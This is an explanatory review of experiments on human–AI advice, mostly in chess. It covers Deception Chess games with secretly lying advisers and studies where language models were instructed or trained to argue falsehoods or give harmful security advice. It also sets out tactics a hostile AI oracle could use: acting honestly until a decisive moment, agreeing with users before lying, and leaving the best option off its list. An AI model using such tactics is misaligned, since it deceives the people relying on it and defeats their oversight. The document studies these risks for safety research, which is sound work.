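An adviser who can recommend only one move in a game should recommend the one with the highest Q. Stockfish's ranking instead assumes best play by both sides.

Here is an illustrative example. A player rated 1000 is considering three moves. Stockfish prefers the first, which wins a knight but exposes the king to an attack. A perfect defender would win from there, but this player would often miss the defence and would score only 40% on average. The second move exchanges queens and leaves a slightly better ending, in which the player would score 62%. The third is a routine developing move, after which they would score 55%. Without advice, the player chooses these moves 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, so

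V = 0.2 × 40% + 0.3 × 62% + 0.5 × 55% = 54.1%

Compared with giving no advice, recommending the queen exchange raises the player's score by about 8 percentage points, while recommending Stockfish's move lowers it by about 14. A grandmaster who almost always finds the defence might score 95% after taking the knight, so Stockfish's move is the right advice for them.

An adviser with only one chance to help must also decide when to use it. If a later position is likely to offer a gain of 12 points, the adviser should stay silent at one that offers 8. The position with the largest Δ is easy to find after the game, but during the game nobody knows which positions will come up. Narayanan and colleagues didn't try to solve this timing problem. In their simulations, they took 100,000 positions at each of five rating levels, changed one move, and had their model of human play finish each game 64 times.

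The gains in those simulations were so small that testing them on people in ordinary positions could have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers used only positions with a predicted gain of at least 20 points. Each of the 20 participants played ten games that began after the human-aware move, ten after Stockfish's move and ten after a human's move. The opponent was always the model, set to a suitable rating.

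The model's predictions were wrong in opposite directions for weaker and stronger players. The human-aware moves beat Stockfish's by more than 35 points among the seven players rated between 800 and 1600, but there was no visible difference among the seven rated between 2000 and 2400. The model seems to have underestimated how well strong players can follow up an engine's move, and may have overestimated how well weak players can.

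With seven players and ten games each, there are 70 games for each kind of move. The standard error of the difference between two win rates is then about 8 percentage points, and somewhat more after allowing for repeated players and positions. The gap of 35 points is much too large to be due to chance. The result for the strongest players is less certain, because a real difference of 10 or 15 points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

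These games help explain the uncharted waters effect. The participants first saw the board after the recommended move had been played, so they could not have copied it without thinking. If the weaker players still did worse after Stockfish's moves than after human-aware ones, the positions must have been the reason. Players rated above 2000 handled both kinds of position about equally well. If players of that strength also make more mistakes after an action signal, reduced effort is a more likely cause than the positions.

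A player who copies an engine's move may go on to make mistakes because the resulting position is too difficult or because the player has stopped thinking. Researchers could tell which by giving that position to someone else with the same rating and the same time on the clock. If the second player makes as many mistakes as the first, the position is too difficult, and if they make fewer, the first had stopped thinking.

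### Whether reasons help

The advice in all these experiments came without reasons. Das and Chernova tested whether adding reasons would help beginners learn (*Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, 2020). They recruited people online who knew the rules of chess and removed those who won every game, since they were probably already experts. This left 60 participants, about 15 in each of four groups.

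One group practised without help. A second saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board. A third saw the highlighted move with a reason taken from Stockfish's evaluation function, which then had over a hundred named factors, such as how freely the pieces could move or how much danger the king was in. The program picked the factors that contributed most to the recommended move's score and put them into a ready-made sentence. The fourth group saw reasons that could also mention that the move captured a piece, gave check or led to checkmate, which were not among Stockfish's factors.

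Participants played nine short endgames against Stockfish on each of three consecutive days. They started from positions in which perfect play would win in fewer than five moves, and had ten moves to win. The help appeared only in the middle three games of each day. Das and Chernova measured performance in the other six, which participants played alone. Their measures were the win rate, with draws and unfinished games counting as half a win, and the average rank of a participant's moves among all the legal ones, scaled from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. With 21 legal moves, the second best would score 95.

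On the first day, the groups had similar win rates. Over the three days, the group with the fuller reasons did significantly better on both measures than the group without help. It also won more often than the group that saw only highlighted moves, though its moves didn't rank significantly higher. Highlighted moves didn't produce a significant improvement over practising without help, either alone or with Stockfish's own factors, even though each participant in those two groups saw about 18 of the engine's best moves a day.

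Das and Chernova conclude that reasons work when they cover everything that matters in the task. The added reasons may instead have helped because they were easier to check. A beginner who reads that a move leads to checkmate can confirm it on the board, but can't easily tell how much it is worth to give the pieces more freedom. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right. It doesn't even show that the added reasons helped, because the two groups given reasons didn't differ significantly in performance. With about 15 people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable.

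A good explanation can evidently make people feel more competent before their results improve. At the end of each day, Das and Chernova asked participants whether they thought they had improved. The group given fuller reasons gave significantly higher ratings than the groups given no reasons on all three days, including the first, when it won no more often than they did.

Every highlighted move in this experiment was the engine's first choice, so it didn't test whether reasons help people to reject bad advice. Reasons could even make that harder. Explanations make an unknown oracle safer only if they help the advisee to tell good moves from bad ones, and they might instead make all of its advice more convincing. In the earlier example, the advisee had a 50% chance of winning alone, 80% with a friendly oracle and 30% with a hostile one, so listening was worthwhile only if the oracle was more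 than 40% likely to be friendly. Suppose more convincing advice raises the chance of winning to 90% with the friendly oracle and lowers it to 10% with the hostile one. The threshold then rises to 0.40/0.80, or 50%, so the advisee needs to be more confident that the oracle is friendly, even though a friendly one now helps more.

The effect of an explanation also seems to depend on how much the user already knows. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, built an AI system that gave decision advice with explanations and observed its use in an online experiment. People with more expertise in the subject trusted the system less. Bayer and colleagues concluded that explanations may be overrated for users with little expertise but are vital for experts.

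This need not contradict Das and Chernova's finding that reasons helped beginners, because Bayer and colleagues studied whether people trust and follow advice, while Das and Chernova studied what people could do after the advice had stopped. A beginner who has no opinion about a move may accept it with or without a reason, and may still learn something from the reason. An expert usually has an opinion already and needs a reason to change it.

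The Lebanese players fit this pattern only partly. When they didn't know which adviser they had, the higher-rated half kept their own answers much more often than the lower-rated half. When they knew the adviser was the master, the difference was small, and the higher-rated players copied the master's answer slightly more often. Some expert distrust may therefore be reasonable caution that goes away once the expert learns how strong the adviser is.

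### How players judge a partner of unknown strength

In the chess variant hand and brain, two people play as a team. The brain names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the hand chooses a move with a piece of that type. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) paired eight members of a chess club with a program and let them choose their role before every move. The players' online ratings ranged from 400 to 2200.

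The program was Maia, which imitates human play, set to a fixed rating of 1500. It was not superhuman, and was probably much weaker than the best of the eight players. The researchers chose it because it makes humanlike mistakes, so the players couldn't trust it blindly. They didn't tell the players which program it was or how strong. Each team played one full game against a computer opponent rated close to the human.

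The teams won five games and drew three, but most of the players had little trust in their partner. Their average trust score was 2.87 out of 6. The five who won gave it 3.53 on average and the three who drew gave it 1.77, though the program was the same strength in every game. The winners may have trusted it more because it played better in their games, or because they gave it credit for the result. Eight players are far too few to tell.

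The players took the role of hand 192 times and brain 189 times, and they changed roles on about a third of their moves. In interviews afterwards, they said that they often let the program choose the piece when they had many options or didn't know what to do, but preferred to name it themselves when they were defending something valuable or trying to avoid a blunder. Keeping that choice in dangerous positions would be a mistake with a much stronger partner, because a weaker player's judgement is most likely to fail there. If the partner were hostile, the harmful habit would be letting it choose when they were confused, because a confused player is the least able to notice a bad suggestion.

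The team lost an average of 43 centipawns on moves where a player had just changed roles, compared with 33 on other moves. Nargund and colleagues found that the direction of the switch made no difference. Switching did not necessarily cause the weaker moves, because players tended to switch in more critical positions, where a mistake does more damage. The statistical test also treats 381 choices by eight people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

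When the program made a surprising move, some of the players thought the move had a point they had missed, and others thought the program was playing aimlessly. Either reaction can be reasonable, depending on how strong the program is, which the players had to guess from a few dozen moves. A player rated 400 can't easily tell whether a 1500-rated partner's surprising move is a mistake or a deep idea, just as a grandmaster can't always tell with Stockfish.

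Before the game, Nargund and colleagues also asked the eight players which role they would prefer with partners of different strengths. Only three then behaved as they had said they would. Surveys that ask people how they would use an AI adviser may therefore be a poor substitute for watching them use one.

### When players rely too little or too much

Underreliance was clearest in the experiment in Lebanon, where players rejected about half of a master's corrections. Clear cases of overreliance are harder to find, because overreliance means following advice that should have been rejected, and an honest engine rarely gives such advice. When the Lebanese players knew that their adviser was the casual player, they still copied between 9.5% and 14.0% of the answers they disagreed with. Research on advisers that are consistently wrong provides much more evidence about overreliance.

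The participant who got lazy was right to copy the recommended move, which was the best one, so they weren't overreliant in this sense. Their mistake was to stop thinking about the rest of the game. A weak player who can't consult Stockfish again should sometimes reject its best move. To know when, they would have to judge how difficult the next ten moves will be, and a player who could do that probably wouldn't need the advice.

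Several differences between the experiments could explain why people resisted advice in one and relied on it in another. The Lebanese players had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while a player who receives an action signal may not have begun to think about the move. The Lebanese players' adviser was a human master rather than an engine. Players know that masters make mistakes, and this one was wrong on a quarter of the positions. Rejecting a correct evaluation only slightly reduced a player's chance of winning $10, and nothing on the page showed that it had been a mistake, whereas rejecting a good move at a critical moment can lose the game.

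No experiment has varied these things one at a time with the same players and positions. A simple first experiment would give everyone the same engine recommendations, tell half the players that the moves came from a master, and have half of each group choose a move before seeing the recommendation. Bouacida and colleagues also recommend comparing human advice with computer advice. If players accepted the engine's moves much more often than the same moves with a master's name on them, reputation would explain most of the difference. If choosing first made players equally reluctant to accept advice from either source, the order would matter more. Having people choose first would then be a simple way to keep them from copying an oracle without thinking, but they would also reject more of its good advice.

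Players who check an honest engine's advice and reject the moves they think are bad would usually do worse than if they accepted every move. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine makes one bad recommendation in a thousand, and a player who checks each one wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Over a thousand moves, the player throws away about fifty good moves to catch at most one bad one. Someone who notices this will sensibly stop checking, and the longer they use the engine, the more sensible that will seem. The same person would then accept every move from a hostile oracle that had behaved like an honest engine until the game that mattered.

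## Experiments in which the adviser is wrong or lies

In November 2023, a few members of the online forum LessWrong tried something close to the experiment Miller and colleagues had proposed, with people in place of the oracles. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a weak player took advice from three stronger ones, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. The game was a small model of people asking more capable AI systems how to make AI safe, when some of those systems may be lying.

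### A win with two liars advising

Zane estimated that the player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. The opponent was the chess program Komodo 12, set to a level that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Using the middle of each range, the Elo formula gives Alex an expected score of about 9% alone and each adviser about 85%. Good advice could therefore raise Alex's expected score far more than bad advice could lower it.

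Another person assigned the roles at random and privately told each adviser their role. Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam Yedidia were the liars. All four discussed the moves in a text chat for about two and a half hours. The liars began by recommending good moves, to avoid giving themselves away.

Alex, playing White, made his first big mistake on move 17, when he took Adam's suggestion to push a pawn to d6 (17.d6). Zane considered two of Black's replies, saw that White would do well against both, and didn't object. Black instead played a pawn move that attacked White's bishop. Engine analysis later showed that White should have retreated and given up the pawn. Zane, the honest adviser, recommended something else, and Alex ended up in a worse position after following that advice.

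Four moves later, Zane wanted to move the queen to d5 (21.Qd5). Aphyer privately agreed that this was the best move, but told Alex that the queen might get trapped there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex moved the queen to d3 instead. After the game, the engine showed that d3 was the best square and that Black could have trapped the queen on d5. Aphyer's invented warning had saved Alex from a blunder that might have lost the game.

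By move 30 the computer had made several simple mistakes. Zane recommended 30.f7, a pawn sacrifice that Zane expected to lead to a simple winning endgame. Everyone else was suspicious, and Alex made a queen move that also won. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser, such as a friendly oracle, should avoid recommending moves that look suspicious. One reader suggested telling the player that the best move is X, but that Y is a safer choice for someone who doubts the adviser's honesty. This would keep the adviser honest, but a liar could say the same about two bad moves.

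Adam admitted to being a liar just before the end, which left Alex to decide between Zane and Aphyer. Alex was 70% sure that Aphyer was the honest one. Adam, a stronger player, was 90% sure it was Zane.

Alex's win is weak evidence that he could sort good advice from bad. If he had picked one adviser at random and copied every suggestion, he would have had a one-in-three chance of picking Zane. Even if following either liar meant certain defeat, his expected score would have been about 28%, three times what he could expect playing alone. The computer also gave away a pawn for nothing on move 28 and made another simple mistake on move 29.

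Aphyer had planned to be honest for most of the game and betray Alex late, but the computer's position collapsed too soon. Aphyer thinks the betrayal would probably have worked if the game had lasted another 15 moves. Alex clearly trusted Aphyer by then. Once, when Zane and Adam both recommended one move and Aphyer casually mentioned another, Alex played Aphyer's without discussing it.

Adam took more risks and lost Alex's trust early. He kept recommending a king move that the other three thought was bad. He later explained that backing down would have looked dishonest, since an honest adviser wouldn't change their mind just because two liars and a weaker player disagreed.

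### A loss with a bigger gap in skill

Zane organised one more game. The player, Max, was new to chess. His three advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. His opponent, Komodo 10, had an official Chess.com rating of 1400, which Zane considered inflated. Conor was the honest adviser, and Blake and Henri were the liars.

Max had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers suggested. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the liars and moved a knight. On move 22, with time running short, Blake told him to capture a rook. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max took the rook and White took his queen. Max was checkmated eleven moves later.

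Max was better than Alex at identifying the liars. He was sure Blake had lied, and when he learned there had been a second liar, he named Henri with 90% confidence. Yet he lost the game by playing a move Blake had suggested. Alex had trusted the wrong person and still won, because he judged each move on its merits and avoided risky positions. Max couldn't do that. He was under time pressure, and if he already suspected Blake, the suspicion didn't prevent the loss.

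Because Max couldn't follow more than a move or two of calculation, his advisers had to argue from general principles. This made it harder for Conor to show that he was right. A liar can find a general principle to support almost any move, and the weaker player can't follow the details that usually determine which principle matters.

Zane thought that confusion about the notation and lack of time had partly spoiled the test. One reader replied that both were part of what the test should measure, because people who rely on AI for difficult research will also be confused and short of time, and a good adviser should anticipate their errors. Another objected that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, and said that nobody would give a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code, whatever help she had. The first reader answered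 that people today may understand the skills needed to control a superintelligent AI about as well as that grandmother understands programming.

Both readers have a point. Comparing beginners who had three honest advisers with beginners who had two liars among the three could separate the effect of confusion from the effect of lying, but the organisers never ran that comparison. If, to use illustrative figures, the first group won 60% of its games and the second won 20%, confusion would explain most of the first group's losses, and the liars would account for the difference of 40 percentage points between the groups.

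### A debate for readers to judge

In the same month, Willis invited readers of the forum to choose a move after reading two imaginary AIs' arguments about it (*AI debate*, 2023). One AI in each pair was honest and the other deceptive, and Willis wrote the arguments for both. He aimed the exercise at players with an international rating below about 1500.

In the first position, the honest AI recommended moving Black's queen to c5, and the deceptive one recommended exchanging queens. Of the five readers who answered, three chose the exchange, including the strongest, who was rated 2100. One of the two who chose correctly did so partly because queen to c5 looked like a move Willis had found with an engine, while the exchange looked like one a person would think of. The deception did little harm, because Black has the better position after either move.

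One reader, who estimated his strength at about 1450, at first trusted the honest AI because its move was close to his own idea. He then tried to follow its main line, found moves he couldn't verify, and became suspicious. By then he was too tired to examine the deceptive AI's argument as closely, so he chose its move. He realised afterwards that he might have distrusted the deceptive AI just as much if he had started with it. An advisee with limited time can reject the honest adviser simply because they checked its argument more carefully.

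In the second position, readers could ask the AIs questions. The honest AI recommended a quiet pawn move that the engine valued at +2 for White. The deceptive one recommended a more aggressive pawn move, valued at −2. One reader questioned both AIs about several lines and bluffed that he was going to ignore them. He was 75% confident in the deceptive AI by the end and played its losing move. The two moves he had said he might play without their help were both worth about 0, so he would have done better to ignore both AIs.

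The deceptive AI had argued that if Black captured a pawn, White could win material with a series of checks and captures. The reader accepted this and never asked the honest AI about it. While answering another question, the honest AI had already told him that the same series, after a different first move, would win material but leave Black slightly better. He didn't see that this strong clue applied, and he wrote afterwards that in a real game he would never have found the flaw.

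His bluff might have worked better against two separate advisers, since Willis answered for both AIs and each in effect knew what the other had said. The exercise also had too few participants to give a meaningful success rate, and Willis was a weaker player than at least one of the people he was trying to fool.

### Is judging a move easier than finding one?

Alex said after his game that judging moves had been much easier than finding them. He had recognised many of the advisers' moves as good although he wouldn't have considered them himself. If judging solutions is also easier than finding them in difficult work generally, people could let a more capable AI propose solutions and then check them. Alex noted that OpenAI's plan for making AI safe relied on this assumption, and that his game hadn't refuted it.

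Alex usually compared several suggestions, at least one of them from an honest adviser, which is easier than judging whether a single suggestion is good. Chris Land, a chess master who commented on the experiment, sometimes shows students a position, offers them three moves and asks which is best. The students compare the three and explain their choice, but overlook a fourth move that checkmates immediately. A liar could therefore recommend a weak move alongside even weaker ones, and the player might never look for a better one.

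Imagine a player who finds the best move 20% of the time alone, and 60% of the time when it is one of three suggestions. An honest oracle that includes the best move in its list triples the player's success rate. A hostile oracle can leave the best move off the list, and if the player then looks beyond the list only half the time, their success rate falls to 10%. The player is equally good at comparing moves in both cases.

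Judging a move can also require finding the best reply to it. Zane, who was rated about 700 points above Alex, didn't find the reply that made 17.d6 a bad move. If a quiet move five turns later refutes a bad move, an advisee who can't find that quiet move will see nothing wrong. Judging is much easier than finding when a good answer is obvious once someone points it out, as with a forced checkmate in two moves. A hostile oracle would avoid giving bad advice in positions like that.

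We can learn little from the two games about an oracle much stronger than its user. The liars in the first game were about as strong as ordinary club players, and at a critical moment they misjudged the position badly enough to help Alex, a mistake a superhuman liar would rarely make. The liars won the second game, where the gap in skill was larger. We would expect that if advice gets harder to judge as the gap grows, but that game also had a beginner who was confused about the notation.

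Alex also had the advantage of seeing how earlier advice had turned out. After 17.d6 left him in a bad position, he noted who had recommended it. One reader suggested testing people on single moves instead, because letting them learn from an adviser's record during the game may be unrealistic.

### Whether people notice that an adviser is always wrong

Ground-truth feedback means being told the right answer after making a decision. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with preregistered hypotheses to test how much people need this feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser,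 for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

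In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation with a model. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. On that question, 95% switched to the model's answer if it had been right all four times before, 80% if it had been right twice, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times. About 40% would have switched by chance.

The second experiment gave 128 students no feedback, and the differences disappeared. The models persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% respectively.

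The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made persuasion much harder. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues chose one that the participant had answered correctly with very high confidence (95% on average). The model therefore always argued for a wrong answer, even if it had been right until then. Half the participants had a conversation with it, and the rest saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

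| The model's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of people to abandon an answer they were almost certain about. The model with a perfect record persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people were much less likely to believe the model that had always been wrong.

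Feedback also made people easier to mislead when it had taught them that the model was reliable. When the previously helpful model argued for something false, feedback raised its success rate from 38% to 67%. With about 50 people in each group, this difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Something similar happened with the two liars in Alex's game. Alex stopped trusting Adam after seeing his advice turn out badly, but came to trust Aphyer, who gave good advice while planning a later betrayal. Feedback therefore helps against an adviser that is always wrong, but can make people more vulnerable to one that lies only when it matters.

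Participants without feedback could sometimes tell when the model was wrong. On the first four questions of the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Those who resisted it evidently didn't conclude that it was a bad adviser, because its record on those questions had no clear effect on responses to the fifth.

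Earlier research suggested that people can use agreement as a clue to judge advisers without feedback. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports that people who received feedback trusted advisers mainly according to their accuracy, while those without it trusted advisers who agreed with their confident judgments. Agreement is a useful clue if the adviser forms an independent opinion and the advisee is usually right when confident. Jones and colleagues removed the clue by having the model agree with each participant on exactly two of the first four questions. A hostile oracle could make the clue misleading by agreeing with whatever the advisee already believes until it needs to lie.

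Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell why the model was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong model rated the likelihood that it was making mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. The reason matters because a person who thinks an adviser is just bad at physics might reasonably go on trusting it about medicine, where a hostile adviser could be just as harmful.

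### Human advisers and the advantage of telling the truth

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults, and all received feedback. The human advisers were other participants, whom the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer. About half the time, the adviser had earlier rejected that answer.

Across all conversations, including those where the participant already agreed, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, they ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%. A good record also helped the model more than it helped human advisers. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. The figures for human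 advisers were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference.

The human advisers knew no more than the people they were advising, so this doesn't show that people prefer a machine to an expert. Their typical messages were also only about a quarter as long as the model's. In the third experiment, conversations changed 42% of answers and bare hints only 17%. The lack of argument might partly explain why the chess players in Lebanon rejected so many of a master's answers, which came as bare evaluations.

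If true claims were easier to defend than false ones, people would have some protection against liars even without feedback. Jones and colleagues tested this by combining all four experiments, and found that the advantage of arguing for the truth depended on how confident the person already was. The model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth if the person was 90% confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive if they were 50% confident. People usually consult an adviser about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest. High confidence wasn't a reliable sign of being right either, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

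Some lies were hard to maintain. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, which people can check with one step of reasoning, and GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5. GPT-5 didn't give up in any of its 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the sourdough question before testing GPT-5, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a falsehood.

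Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for being right, so participants may not have tried very hard. Each person also had only five short conversations, and might have learned more about the adviser over several months.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An advisee who can't judge an answer might still be able to decline to act on it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any of them unanswered. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

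In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. When nothing depended on being right, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence when nothing was at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people without the AI and 75.9 for people with it.

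The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% means that the AI eliminated about two thirds of the correct answers people would have given alone, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses.

Three of the experiments also tested a financial incentive. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the fourth of the five experiments, which reminded people of these terms at every question, the incentive reduced the average number of times they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%.

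They would still have been much better off without the AI. They got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, which works out at a loss of 6 cents per question. People playing for the same money without the AI got 27% right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, a loss of about half a cent per question. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, and people again declined very few questions, 1% without money at stake and 7% with it.

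Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose AI assistant usually gets film questions right could reasonably trust it about a uniform, and the researchers found that stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments show how easily people carry the habit of trusting a reliable adviser over to an unreliable one, not that they were foolish to trust the AI. None of the participants received feedback that might have broken the habit.

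### Advisers that turn hostile partway through

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up the security of a Windows computer with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

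Participants were most suspicious when the advice contradicted something they knew, as when the chatbot told them to turn off the automatic screen lock. They generally accepted its bad advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the explanation that one might catch what another had missed fitted their own beliefs. Participants probably followed the advice more than people would in ordinary life, because some of the written tasks told them to base their decision on what the chatbot said, and they had no internet access to check it. The experiment had no group that received bad advice from the start, so it can't show whether the three good answers made people more trusting.

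None of these experiments used a superhuman chess adviser, although building one would be much easier now than when Miller and colleagues proposed it. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an attempt to train hostile chess oracles or to test people against them. Zane never got beyond two games. The closest later work may be *Under the Influence* (2026), in which one language model plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, while another gives it helpful or malicious advice.

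The liars that people have faced so far were amateur chess players, ordinary participants, or language models instructed or trained to give wrong answers. None had practised against people over thousands of games and learned which lies worked. The sneaky model trained by Kirchner and colleagues practised only against a smaller program, but people still became worse at judging its solutions as the training went on.

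## Human play and human–engine teams since engines became stronger

Most experiments on advice last an hour or two and pay participants little for good decisions. Chess players, by contrast, have combined their own judgement with engines since the 1990s, in tournaments with titles and prize money at stake. The engines were not designed to deceive them, so the results are not evidence about deceptive advisers. But they can help show whether a person who is free to reject a stronger adviser's moves does better than the adviser would alone.

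### Two ways to measure a team

A person who uses an engine may play better than before and still play worse than the engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi keep these two comparisons apart with a pair of formulas. P(H) is the human's performance alone, P(A) is the engine's, and P(H+A) is the team's:

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

The expression max{P(H), P(A)} means whichever of the two is larger.

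Suppose that, against the same opponents, a club player scores 10% alone and an engine scores 80% alone. Together they score 74%, because the player sometimes rejects the engine's move. The team scores 64 percentage points more than the player alone (augmentation) and 6 points less than the engine alone (a synergy of −6). The player is right to think the engine helps, but would have scored more by copying every move.

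Researchers who compare assisted players only with unassisted ones measure augmentation, not synergy. Of the 84 chess studies in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey, only 7 evaluated synergy, and none of the 28 that involved language models did.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess in 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. Each player could consult a computer engine before choosing a move. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew the first match 3–3 in León, Spain. The engine was supposed to calculate tactics and catch blunders, while the player supplied the strategy and made the decisions.

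In the 2000s, teams in online "freestyle" tournaments could use as many people and engines as they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the best-known of these tournaments in 2005, although grandmasters with engines also took part. Kasparov, as quoted in *AI in Chess* (2026), concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

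Kasparov used "process" to mean the way a team uses its engines. For example, a team could give the same position to three engines and spend most of its time on the moves they rate differently. A grandmaster might instead use one engine to check whether his favourite move is safe, and play it if it is. The team could easily choose better moves than the grandmaster, even if none of its members could beat him without help.

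However, one tournament is weak evidence for a general rule. If many teams of about equal strength enter, one of them has to win, and people will then attribute the win to whatever was unusual about that team. The amateurs' victory shows that they could compete with grandmasters when both had engines, but not how much of their success came from their process rather than luck or better computers.

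Engines have become much stronger since 2005. In the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine called Zor finished first and the best human–engine team came third. This is only one tournament, but the result is what we would expect if people had less and less to add to an engine's play.

### Which human skills still predicted results

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) draws on much more data. It covers 112 people who had played with engines in official tournaments up to 2017, and includes their ordinary tournament games. Some of the engine tournaments were for "centaurs", players who could consult an engine at any time but chose the moves themselves. In the others, the engine chose every move, but a person had selected the engine and adjusted its settings. The players' ratings averaged just over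 1800, and their engines' about 3155.

In ordinary chess, the stronger player usually won. An extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation in this group) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16.

In centaur games, a player's rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning. A higher rating slightly reduced the chance of losing, by 0.01% according to Krakowski and colleagues, who call the effect negligible. If that figure is for a single rating point, as their other estimates are, 183 points would reduce the chance of losing by about 2 percentage points, still far less than 16. Ratings also didn't predict results when the engine chose every move, but with only 122 such games, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

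The rating of a player's engine made no detectable difference to results, probably because anyone could download a strong one. The player's own record in earlier games of the same type did predict results. Players whose record was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game and, in games where the engine chose every move, 8.4 points less likely to lose. Krakowski and colleagues interpret this as a separate skill in working with engines. In centaur games, this skill was unrelated to ordinary chess strength. In the other engine games, stronger chess players seemed to have slightly less of it, though this could be chance.

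It isn't clear what the skill consists of. Krakowski and colleagues inferred it from results, and an extensive search turned up no account of how people add value when the engine makes all the moves, perhaps because players kept their settings secret. The skill may include knowing where different engines go wrong, since people who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games. But the researchers don't seem to have controlled for the speed of the players' computers, and a player who always had a faster machine would also have looked skilled.

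These results support half of Kasparov's claim. Strength at chess stopped mattering much once everyone had an engine, and something else about the players started to matter. The results can't show synergy between human and engine, because the study didn't test engines alone against the centaurs' opponents.

The differences between players also shrank. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of games in which the engine chose every move. Players made unusually bad moves about a sixth as often in centaur games as in ordinary games.

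### Correspondence chess and its draws

Correspondence chess players send each other their moves over months or years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and its world championship is now the most serious competition for people who use them. Almost all games in the championship now end in draws.

| World championship final | Games finished | Draws | Games with a winner |
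|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | 136 | 119 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd | 136 | 126 | 10, all because a player died |
| 34th, as reported in 2026 | about 57 of 105 | all | none |

The figures for the 32nd final come from the results table in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). Excluding the player who lost 13 games, only 4 of the 120 games among the other sixteen players had a winner. Edwards won the title on a tiebreak after two wins and fourteen draws. In another article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he writes that one of his wins resulted from a clerical error.

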